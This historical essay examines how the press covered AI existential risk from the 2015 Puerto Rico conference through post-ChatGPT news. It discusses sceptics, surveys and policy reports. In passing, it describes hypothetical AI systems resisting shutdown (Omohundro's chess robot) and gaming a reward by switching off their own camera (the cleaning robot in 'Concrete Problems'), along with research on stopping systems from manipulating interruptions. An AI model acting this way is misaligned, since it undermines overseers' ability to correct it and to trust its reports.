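The meeting took place at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. The organising committee, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), included Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the three founders of DeepMind. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had debated each other on Overcoming Bias six years earlier, sat on different panels, Hanson's on the economy and Yudkowsky's on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. Bostrom, Tallinn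 and Musk gave talks in Yudkowsky's session, as did Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who doubted that such an explosion would happen.

The Future of Life Institute kept the media out of the meeting and asked participants not to repeat each other's remarks without permission, to encourage candid discussion. Researchers who feared looking alarmist had good reason to want the same. Tegmark recalled in his list of myths for the institute that the audience laughed loudly when Stuart Russell's talk mentioned the belief that only luddites who know little about AI worry about it. The AI researchers there still disagreed about a great deal. Their median estimate for when human-level AI would become at least as likely as not was 2045, but some guessed it would take hundreds of years or more.

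Because no reporters were present, much of the early coverage a week later relied on a short letter and on what Musk and Hawking had already said elsewhere.

### One letter and its headlines

The Future of Life Institute published the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 January 2015. The letter said that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and recommended research on how to get such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It also said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". An accompanying twelve-page document was more specific, covering topics from liability for driverless cars to the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence.

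People with very different opinions could sign a letter like that. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Hawking signed it, but so did two of the best-known sceptics about AI risk: Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI.

Statt (2015) began *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, an article for the technology site CNET, with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he put it decades away. He then quoted the open letter accurately, and the first signatories he mentioned were from DeepMind, universities and large technology companies.

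The BBC's headline, "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", was worse, because the letter's signatories had made no such pledge. They wanted more research and did not object to making AI more capable. Most of the article was a fair summary, but it ended with Hawking's December warning about the end of the human race. Hawking had signed the letter, but his warning isn't in it, and a hurried reader could easily have thought it was.

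Other outlets presented the same material differently. The news agency AFP used a short, accurate headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* summed up the proposal as an attempt to avoid creating "mechanized Horsemen of the Apocalypse". Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, regretted that few journalists had seriously reviewed the longer document. FLI does not seem to have objected to the headlines at first. Its own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), listed the BBC and CNET among its samples of media coverage.

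### Sofge's attack and his correction

In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Erik Sofge accused other journalists of lying to their readers. He complained that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped write the open letter on AI they were covering, and that both had relied instead on Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who were not AI researchers.

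Sofge interviewed people involved in the letter. Selman told him that it was meant to calm the public and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software digging too far into an applicant's private data. Superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us", Selman said, and a few people could study it, as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible.

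Selman also gave a technical reason to doubt an intelligence explosion: more computing power doesn't bring a proportional gain in ability. A program that has to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices has 2^n combinations to check, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices. In Bostrom's formula, this would make recalcitrance rise steeply. The objection is a good one against a machine that relies on exhaustive search, but it is weaker against one that finds better methods, as human mathematicians do when they solve hard problems without trying every combination.

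Sofge concluded that very few researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence, and that FLI wanted people to explore the question without particular urgency. On 15 January Musk announced that he was giving FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Sofge then added a correction to his article, admitting that he had underplayed FLI's interest in acting immediately on superintelligence, or had perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was.

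The critic of this coverage was right that the headlines exaggerated what the letter said, but he understated what some of the people behind the letter feared. He had relied on Selman, whose "us" did not include Bostrom, Tallinn or Russell, and on Krakovna, who was trying to correct the frightening stories of the previous few days. The organisers had given one of the conference's five sessions entirely to the intelligence explosion.

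Robert McMillan's report for *Wired*, *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015), came closer to showing the actual mix of views. It described a talk in which Tallinn recalled watching a DeepMind program master the arcade game *Breakout*. He admired the program but also thought he was seeing a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin, with a sudden, unexpected ability. McMillan then quoted Murray Shanahan, a robotics professor who had been on Yudkowsky's panel, on the need to deal with more ordinary worries first. Musk, whom reporters had quoted for months in place of researchers, told the press that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them.

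### Why the sceptics were not worried

The sceptics' most famous line came from Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He explained in the same interview, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that people may colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and overcrowding and pollution may then kill many of them, but nobody today can do anything useful about it.

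Ng thought human-level AI was similarly far off because it needed very different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a way that nobody had yet built into a machine. He was much more concerned about jobs, and by 2017 he was complaining that talk of evil AI was being used to cover up job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

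LessWrong members discussed the interview in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for Unfriendly AI). One member thought the interview mixed up three questions: whether AI is coming soon, whether it will be evil as in Hollywood films, and whether intelligence and goals are independent. Ng had rejected the first two ideas, but MIRI didn't rely on either. MIRI held that nobody could be confident of having enough time. The member conceded that this didn't answer Ng's simplest point, that he couldn't see a problem to work on. The document attached to the FLI letter listed problems to work on, which partly answered him.

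The member who started the thread first wrote in its title that Ng "disses" these concerns. Another reader objected that Ng had done no such thing, and the title was soon softened, whereas newspaper readers can rarely get a headline changed so easily.

Rodney Brooks, whose former company makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, explained his reasons at greater length in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). A program can learn to pick out pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. A Roomba finds its way around a house without knowing that houses or people exist. Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions of its own, a real understanding of the world, and enough insight into people to outwit them, and that faster computers alone would not provide these. For example, winged aircraft had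 existed for more than a century before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird, and they did it by working out the mathematics of stalling, which computers only helped with.

Brooks argued that a machine would have to be malevolent to be dangerous, a mistake that Price and others had already tried to correct. A Roomba does not distinguish a person from a chair, and Price and the others feared something close to a very capable machine with the same indifference. Brooks's point about outwitting people is better, because even an indifferent machine would have to understand its opponents to defeat them.

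Brooks was also inconsistent about dates. He cited a MIRI report on 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else and tended to put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and he concluded that everybody was guessing. In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, a LessWrong member asked one of the report's authors whether this was a fair summary, and the author answered "Yeah". But Brooks also wrote that a dangerous AI was most likely centuries away, and he had no good basis for that claim if experts can't forecast AI.

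Etzioni's main argument was that people wrongly assume an intelligent machine will have a will of its own. In an essay quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compared this to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He added that programs could not yet pass a science test for nine-year-olds. They have since passed much harder tests, but his argument about autonomy doesn't depend on their test results.

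Karnofsky had made a more careful version of Etzioni's argument in 2012, when he distinguished tools from agents. A similar reply applies to both, because Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off without inventing a goal of its own. Etzioni's calculator is safe because nobody has asked it to achieve anything in the world, so the question is whether people will build machines that act by themselves. A LessWrong reader pointed out in the thread *Etzioni* that in 1994 he had co-written one of the most widely read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety.

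LeCun also separated intelligence from autonomy, but he had another reason to dislike the coverage. In an interview quoted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said the field had gone through several "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed because people had promised things they couldn't deliver. Stories about imminent superintelligence raised the same kind of expectations. Yoshua Bengio, who ran a machine learning laboratory in Montreal, told Popular Science in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* that talk of extreme danger could scare away students and investors, and that somebody who believed it might attack researchers.

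Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, had spoken at Puerto Rico and contributed to the letter. In the World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us*, he considered a robot that is asked to dry up a spill and goes on to dry up the oceans. He thought a robot clever enough to do that would almost certainly see why it was a bad idea. The orthogonality thesis directly answers this argument, since a robot could see that people would object and still not care. George also expected progress to be slow and public, with each advance celebrated. If he was right, people would have time to correct their mistakes, a position Hanson had held in 2008.

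Bengio rejected explosive self-improvement for a similar reason. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016) quoted him explaining that machines learn slowly, from millions of examples, and in very specialised ways. This described the machines of 2016 well. A LessWrong member called Manfred replied that Bengio's argument answered the claim that extinction was imminent, but not the possibility that it might come later.

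### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In September 2016 Etzioni tried to settle what experts thought by asking them. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it had honoured for long and important contributions. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, or 41 per cent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages, from which the numbers of fellows follow:

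| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable future. By that definition, 92.5 per cent of the fellows who replied did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future. He presented the result in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

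Stuart Russell had taken part in the survey and was annoyed by Etzioni's interpretation of it. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell was one of the best-known researchers worried about AI, but he had answered "more than 25 years", which Etzioni counted as evidence that researchers weren't worried. Bostrom was also worried, though he thought superintelligence might well take longer than most experts expected. Dafoe and Russell remarked that the same figures could have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

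They compared the logic to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is one example of an eminent expert being badly wrong about timing, and it doesn't show how often experts make such mistakes.

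Etzioni had meant his survey as an answer to one that Bostrom had carried out with the philosopher Vincent Müller and cited in *Superintelligence*. Müller and Bostrom had asked several groups, including the hundred most-cited AI researchers, when human-level AI was likely to exist. On average across all the groups, respondents gave it an even chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom also asked how it would affect humanity. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect would be bad on balance or an existential catastrophe.

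The two surveys are easy to reconcile. A fellow who thought superintelligence had a 40 per cent chance of arriving within 25 years would probably have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form, because that was still more likely. Müller and Bostrom's survey would have recorded the 40 per cent, which makes it much more useful for judging risk. However, only 29 of the hundred most-cited researchers answered it, and those who take human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to reply. Its figure of 15 per cent also combines extinction with outcomes that are merely bad on balance, which might include mass unemployment.

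Dafoe and Russell were clearly right about what Etzioni's survey showed. Its results were compatible with widespread concern, though they could not demonstrate it. Many AAAI fellows had at least supported safety research. When the AAAI's magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor noted that many fellows had signed it.

Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted the apology. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied, though he still disagreed about many details of the argument.

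### Headlines that claimed "the experts"

Dafoe and Russell quoted the headline of Etzioni's article as "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". By November 2019, when AI Impacts consulted the article, the headline was "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". This is softer, but it still concerns a question that was not in the survey. Dafoe and Russell's reply has also appeared under two headlines. In one, "the Experts" are worried about existential risk, and in the other "We" are. "We" is more accurate because it refers to Dafoe and Russell, not to experts in general.

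Journalists had been making similar claims since early 2015. Sofge's 2015 Popular Science article, *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*, relied on four people from three organisations: LeCun, Bengio, and the Vicarious co-founders George and D. Scott Phoenix. Sofge said he had picked them for their work on machine learning, not for their opinions, and he printed their answers almost in full. That was a better method than most reporters used, but four people are too few to represent a field. All four are also on FLI's list of prominent signatories.

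In January 2015, CNET presented "Artificial Intelligence Experts" as worried about AI. That March, *Fortune* published *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015). In December, *The Washington Post* ran a long feature. A reader's summary of it on Slashdot, *The AI Anxiety*, described "actual experts" as still dismissing the worries as premature.

Scott Alexander thought sceptics kept changing whose opinion counted. When he first took an interest in AI risk, around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than internet crackpots believed in it. After Gates, Hawking and Musk had voiced concern, people told him that no real expert believed in it. A writer at Econlib saw clever people listed on both sides and compared the dispute to the one over the minimum wage. Economists disagree about the minimum wage, he wrote, because nobody knows enough to say who is right,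 and if the same was true of extinction, he was very worried.

### Whether the press made the sides look further apart

Tegmark suspected that press quotations had made the disagreement look bigger than it was. Someone who had read about Bill Gates only in a tabloid might think Gates expected superintelligence any day, and a reader who knew only Ng's line about Mars might think Ng didn't care about safety. Tegmark said Ng did care, but gave priority to nearer problems because he expected human-level AI later.

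In May 2015, Alexander published a collection of AI researchers' views on risk in response to *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post by the novelist and former Microsoft manager Ramez Naam on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Naam had quoted four sceptics (Etzioni, LeCun, Ng and Michael Littman of Brown University) and nobody who disagreed with them.

Alexander listed ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The list included Russell and Richard Sutton, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning, who had warned in Puerto Rico that "superintelligent slaves" would become "superintelligent adversaries". David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, called machines that design better machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". The list is enough to refute the claim that no serious AI researcher was concerned.

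The names Alexander listed don't show how common concern was, because he chose them himself, with suggestions from people at MIRI and FLI. He also included researchers who expected superintelligence soon as well as those who feared it. Hans Moravec, for example, looked forward to robots replacing people and called the robots our evolutionary heirs.

Alexander also argued that sceptics and their opponents mostly wanted the same thing. Both thought that a few bright people should start working on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. His evidence came from longer interviews with researchers whom headlines had presented as dismissive. The table compares what the press quoted with what some of these researchers said elsewhere.

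| Researcher | What readers mostly saw | What he also said or did |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Worrying about killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years |
| LeCun | Most people who ask about runaway AI are not AI researchers | Even a very unlikely risk deserves precautions and ethics panels |
| Horvitz | "Out of Control AI Will Not Kill Us" | Even a small chance is worth time and effort now |
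| Etzioni | Intelligence is not autonomy | Research like Bostrom's has merit; signed the FLI letter |
| Brooks | Relax, the danger is centuries away | Worrying about it is an immense waste of time |

Tegmark's claim fits LeCun and Horvitz very well. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (KDnuggets, 2014), LeCun said that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". A year later, *Popular Science* paraphrased him as calling human-level AI a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal. Etzioni's remark about Bostrom appeared in an *Inverse* article in which he also attacked Musk for using religious imagery against the field.

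Whether the press quoted Ng fairly is harder to judge. Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Bostrom attributed Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars to an unnamed "leading researcher" and left out the reasoning. It also had the researcher say that he didn't "worry" about the danger, whereas Ng had told Fusion, more narrowly, that he didn't "work on" it. But Ng used the broader wording himself. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quoted him at a conference saying that "Worrying about killer robots today" was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and a reporter who printed that was quoting him fairly.

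The claim doesn't fit Brooks, who published his harshest remarks in his own essay, with no reporter involved. He and Russell disagreed about whether anybody should be working on the problem, and quoting them better would not have changed that.

The agreement Alexander found also committed people to rather little. Someone could sign a letter calling for AI to do what people want without taking a view on extinction, and "a few people" might mean five researchers or five hundred. He acknowledged that a serious disagreement remained about whether the problem could wait, and thought it depended on whether AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react. Hanson and Yudkowsky had spent weeks on that question, but Alexander saw little sign that most researchers with opinions on AI risk had considered it.

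### Hostility and indifference inside machine learning

David Krueger was a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory during these years and already worried about AI. In 2026 he recalled raising the subject with colleagues, and his account suggests that the press was not the main obstacle. Many researchers dismissed *Superintelligence* as philosophy. Russell, who wrote the standard textbook, should have been harder to dismiss, but researchers around Krueger wrote him off as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", meaning approaches older than machine learning.

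Neural networks had been unfashionable for decades and had begun to succeed only around 2012. Krueger thought researchers who had just been proved right did not want to hear that their success might be dangerous.

Krueger remembered the mockery fading by about 2016, when people became polite but uninterested. At conferences he would tell a stranger that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. The stranger would say that was cool, then describe his own work on computer vision. If Krueger asked whether the stranger was worried about AI destroying the world, he usually said "not really." Krueger felt that people were treating him like a member of a cult and changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

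These are one man's memories, about ten years old, and he had strong opinions on the subject. He was more cheerful in a 2016 comment under V_V's LessWrong post, where he wrote that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all shifted their positions on the issue and that there had been "tremendous progress" in the field's attitude, although he doubted that it would go far enough. Both accounts describe a decline in open hostility, and they differ mostly in how much he expected to follow from it.

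The press may have contributed to the attitudes he met, since his colleagues had seen the same Terminator pictures as everyone else. But a misleading headline can't explain why someone who can question a worried researcher in person would rather talk about computer vision.

The disagreement also continued after this period. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton later shared much of the concern, while LeCun, according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, called fears of extinction "preposterous". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lists prominent researchers' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, which range from 99 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (LeCun).

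## What the coverage changed in research, policy and later news

From 2013, people who worked on AI risk renamed their organisations and their research, and in October 2016 the White House and a committee of the British Parliament published reports on AI. The renaming and the reports followed the first big bursts of press coverage, but that doesn't show that the coverage caused them. In several cases there is better evidence, either a stated reason or a citation.

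### A new name and a milder vocabulary

The Singularity Institute became MIRI in January 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, who announced the change, said the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with Singularity University, which had taken over its annual Singularity Summit the month before. The timing, two months after newspapers had called CSER a "Terminator centre", suggests the institute wanted to sound more serious, but that was not the reason he gave.

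The press may have added to that confusion. *Time*'s 2011 cover story had linked the word "singularity" to Ray Kurzweil and living forever, and *The New York Times* had done much the same in its feature on Singularity University. That was reason enough for an institute worried about extinction to drop the word, but Muehlhauser gave a different reason.

When the Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI, it kept its argument. It put the new name on the cover of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, but left "the Singularity Institute" in the text. The paper uses I. J. Good's term "intelligence explosion" and describes "the Singularity" as later authors' name for the same idea.

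The press had a clearer influence on the phrase "robust and beneficial", from the title of the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015. Bart Selman said the letter was meant to calm the public, and Max Tegmark later wrote in *Life 3.0* that he had wanted to shift the conversation from worrying to working. Both men were explaining their own choices afterwards, but their accounts fit the institute's decision to keep reporters out of the conference that produced the letter. The phrase also suited the researchers who were asked to sign it, because "robust" was already a technical word for a system that keeps working when conditions change.

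The best-documented case is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about "accidents", defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". They acknowledged that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent machines, but thought researchers could study accidents without such scenarios, which tended to produce "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". On Google's research blog, Olah made the same complaint about public discussion.

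"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase to cross the room faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera. While experimenting with mops, it might put a wet one in an electrical socket. The vase example illustrates Steve Omohundro's point about the chess robot on a small scale, because a goal that mentions only cleaning gives no weight to anything else in the room. A graduate student could recreate that problem and measure whether a solution worked, which nobody could do with a superintelligence.

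Amodei and his colleagues clearly worded *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in reaction to the public debate. But the work they cited for that debate was Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which newspapers were reviewing, so we can't tell from the paper how much of the influence came from the newspapers and how much from the book.

The new vocabulary also had drawbacks. "Accidents" covers both a broken vase and human extinction, so a researcher could work on accidents for years without forming an opinion about extinction. The word also suggests a malfunction, whereas Omohundro's robot resists being switched off because it is good at pursuing its goal.

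### Fewer reporters and more specialists

In 2012, Anders Sandberg considered the idea of talking only to important people, but doubted that it would work because they are afraid of looking silly too. Organisations concerned about AI risk later moved in that direction anyway. MIRI, which no longer had a public conference to run, concentrated on mathematical research.

In 2017 Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, made a general case against mass publicity. In Vaughan's "fidelity model", how many people a channel reaches matters less than whether it conveys an idea accurately. That depends on how much detail the channel allows, the setting in which people meet the idea, and whether they can ask questions. A newspaper article reaches many people but does badly on all three counts, unlike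 a long conversation, which reaches few.

Vaughan was writing about effective altruism as a whole, so the model is not direct evidence of the effects of AI coverage. But it accurately describes the problem with that coverage, because readers of the CSER stories had nobody to ask why an indifferent machine would be dangerous.

The strategy has a weakness that the model doesn't remove. When advocates avoid reporters, the reporters still write their stories and quote other people, as they quoted Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking after the Puerto Rico conference.

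### Two reports on the same day

On 12 October 2016, the White House published "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence", a report by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council. The committee described an intelligence explosion after which people might lose control of their future or die out. It noted that science fiction had long told this story and that "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to it. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

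The committee reasoned that general AI was at least decades away, and that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, fund long-term research, and watch for signs of unexpectedly fast progress. This approach is sensible if progress is slow enough to watch, but a government that waited for signs could be too late if a machine might improve as suddenly as Eliezer Yudkowsky expected. The committee had in effect sided with Robin Hanson.

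The reference to industry leaders is good evidence that famous outsiders had helped bring superintelligence to the attention of American officials, and they had made the subject hard to leave out. For practical safety work, however, the same document used the cleaning robot from "Concrete Problems", a technical paper that offered something to do about the subject.

The British report came out on the same day. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) is mostly about jobs, skills, bias, transparency and legal liability. The MPs started their inquiry in March 2016, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. They did not say that alarming articles had prompted the inquiry, and their published questions did not mention superintelligence. They called AlphaGo's victory, also in March,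 a watershed.

The MPs wrote very little directly about superintelligence. They noted disagreement about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all, then quoted "Professor Stephen Hawking and others" on the danger of dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The quotation comes from the 2014 *Huffington Post* article, and the committee credited it much as *The Independent* had, naming Hawking in the text and the AI researcher Stuart Russell in a footnote. This is documented influence, but the committee included very little of the article's argument, and the quoted sentence gives no reason to think that a machine's goals might differ from ours.

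In their discussion of safety, the MPs also covered a more important idea, without mentioning extinction. They described work by Google DeepMind and Oxford academics on code that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. The work addressed Omohundro's off-switch problem, and one of the Oxford researchers was Stuart Armstrong of FHI. The MPs cited a BBC story about a "kill switch" for this work, and in the next sentence they cited "Concrete Problems".

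The MPs relied on the press much more for harms that had already happened. The committee cited *New Scientist*, the *Daily Mail*, the BBC and *The Daily Telegraph* on DeepMind's access to hospital records. It cited an *Economist* article headlined "Frankenstein's paperclips" on a Google app that had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, and a *New Scientist* article called "Forget killer robots" for the claim that developers overlook bias. Both headlines alluded to dramatic AI risks, but the committee cited the articles on other problems.

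Organisations concerned about AI risk also gave evidence to the MPs directly. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), a transcript of the hearing on 24 May, lists a joint written submission from FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford policy group. Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI appeared as a witness. The committee used his evidence on transparency, medical privacy and governance, and took FHI and CSER as proof that Britain led the world in thinking about these questions.

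The four organisations wanted a commission like the one Mary Warnock had led on the ethics of IVF in the 1980s, and the MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The organisations don't deserve all the credit, since the innovation charity Nesta had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission that February. But specific paragraphs are linked to them by name, and none can be linked to the Terminator headlines in the same way.

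Newspapers then covered the committee's report. In *Government is completely unprepared for the coming robot takeover, MPs warn*, Griffin (2016) reported in *The Independent* that Britain had no strategy for the skills workers would need. The "takeover" in the headline referred to robots taking jobs. The article's picture, which showed the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson with a friendly robot called Pepper, was an improvement on 2012. Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, also referred to film. She said in the press release, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), that AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars*.

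### Extinction against present harms

Six days before the two reports, Baum (2016) described AI experts as split into two groups. One wanted action now against superintelligent machines, even if they were decades or centuries away, because they could cause such a large catastrophe. The other considered this speculative and preferred to focus on existing and near-future AI. Baum, who had reviewed James Barrat's book favourably in 2013, argued that some actions would serve both groups' aims. Research on interrupting a machine safely is a reasonable example.

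Others thought the two concerns competed. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that worry about superintelligence distracted from problems AI was already causing, such as police software that sent officers back to the same poor districts. She began with the warnings of Musk and Bostrom, and suggested that the people who feared a machine as an apex predator were mostly affluent white men with little else to fear from AI. The Commons committee cited her article repeatedly. Her article shows an effect of the coverage that its subjects did not want. Musk's fame had given critics a person to object to, and they objected to who he was as well as what he had claimed.

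The dispute grew much larger in 2023. In March, FLI called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics called these warnings hype, a distraction, or both.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) made the most systematic case for this view. They searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers on AI and existential risk, and read the 81 that met their criteria. Many of these papers compared machines with people as if the two were competing, or assumed that advanced AI would be conscious. Others gave probabilities or dates for events that nobody knows how to predict. One paper estimated a 5 per cent chance of AGI within a few years, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity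 by 2100. Almost none discussed the chips, electricity, money and political conditions that such machines would need.

Bareis and colleagues concluded that policymakers should treat these futures mostly as "wishful worries", a phrase the historian David Brock had used for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people actually face. They also pointed out that attention is limited and that companies selling AI gain from making it sound enormously powerful.

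Their complaint about consciousness is a fair criticism of the papers they quoted, but it barely weakens the case made by MIRI, Tegmark or Omohundro, whose arguments didn't require a conscious machine. Their complaint that chips and money were left out is stronger. Hanson raised a similar objection in 2008, when he asked why one project should outgrow an economy it depended on. The philosopher David Thorstad gives the objection in detail in one of the 81 papers. He argues that claims of runaway growth in machine intelligence depend on improvement getting faster and faster, whereas chips are approaching physical limits and each new research result takes more effort than the last.

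The review represents the whole debate less reliably. People had worked out the AI risk argument on blogs and in books, which the two databases mostly leave out. Bareis and colleagues also admitted that critical authors seemed to publish elsewhere, so the sample may make academics look more credulous than they are.

Bareis and colleagues did not measure whether warnings of extinction distracted from present harms. Showing that would require evidence that the warnings drew money, laws or reporting that would otherwise have gone to those harms. They did find politicians repeating the warnings. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. But the researchers also credited the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, with moving the subject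 to the centre of American policy. Andreessen had publicly ridiculed fears of extinction, and Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

The charge of hype fits 2023 much better than the years when the argument was forming. Company leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had products to sell when they signed the 2023 statement, and readers were right to keep that in mind. But Yudkowsky had no product in 2008, and in 2015 the heads of AI research at Facebook and Baidu were telling reporters not to worry.

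Some academic critics still misread Bostrom's argument. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) objected that software with a fixed goal would never adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom claimed that domination would be useful as a means to almost any purpose. Grba also blamed "eager media coverage" for spreading AI speculation and making it more sensational. Newspapers had made the same mistake about Bostrom's argument, but they aren't solely to blame for Grba's misreading, because Grba had plenty of books and papers to work from.

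### What the news looked like after ChatGPT

Coverage of AI jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected articles from 18 popular English-language news sites for the six months on either side of that date. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, just over sixfold, although they call the rise tenfold in their abstract.

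After ChatGPT's release, the share of articles with at least one danger-related sentence rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, as measured by a program that identifies what kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a person at risk. Based on the average number of articles per month, that means about 50 such articles a month before ChatGPT and about 377 after it. Most of this increase came from growth in the total number of articles.

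Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those published before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those published afterwards. Much of the increase came from specific harms such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague or unspecified threats also roughly doubled. Ryazanov and colleagues left out newspapers that charge for access, including *The New York Times*, on which most earlier studies had relied. Their figures therefore cover a different part of the press and can't be combined with the older counts to show a single trend.

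Extinction remained a small part of this. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had a language model pick out 16,312 that mentioned a negative effect of AI, then sort the effects into categories:

| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
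|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
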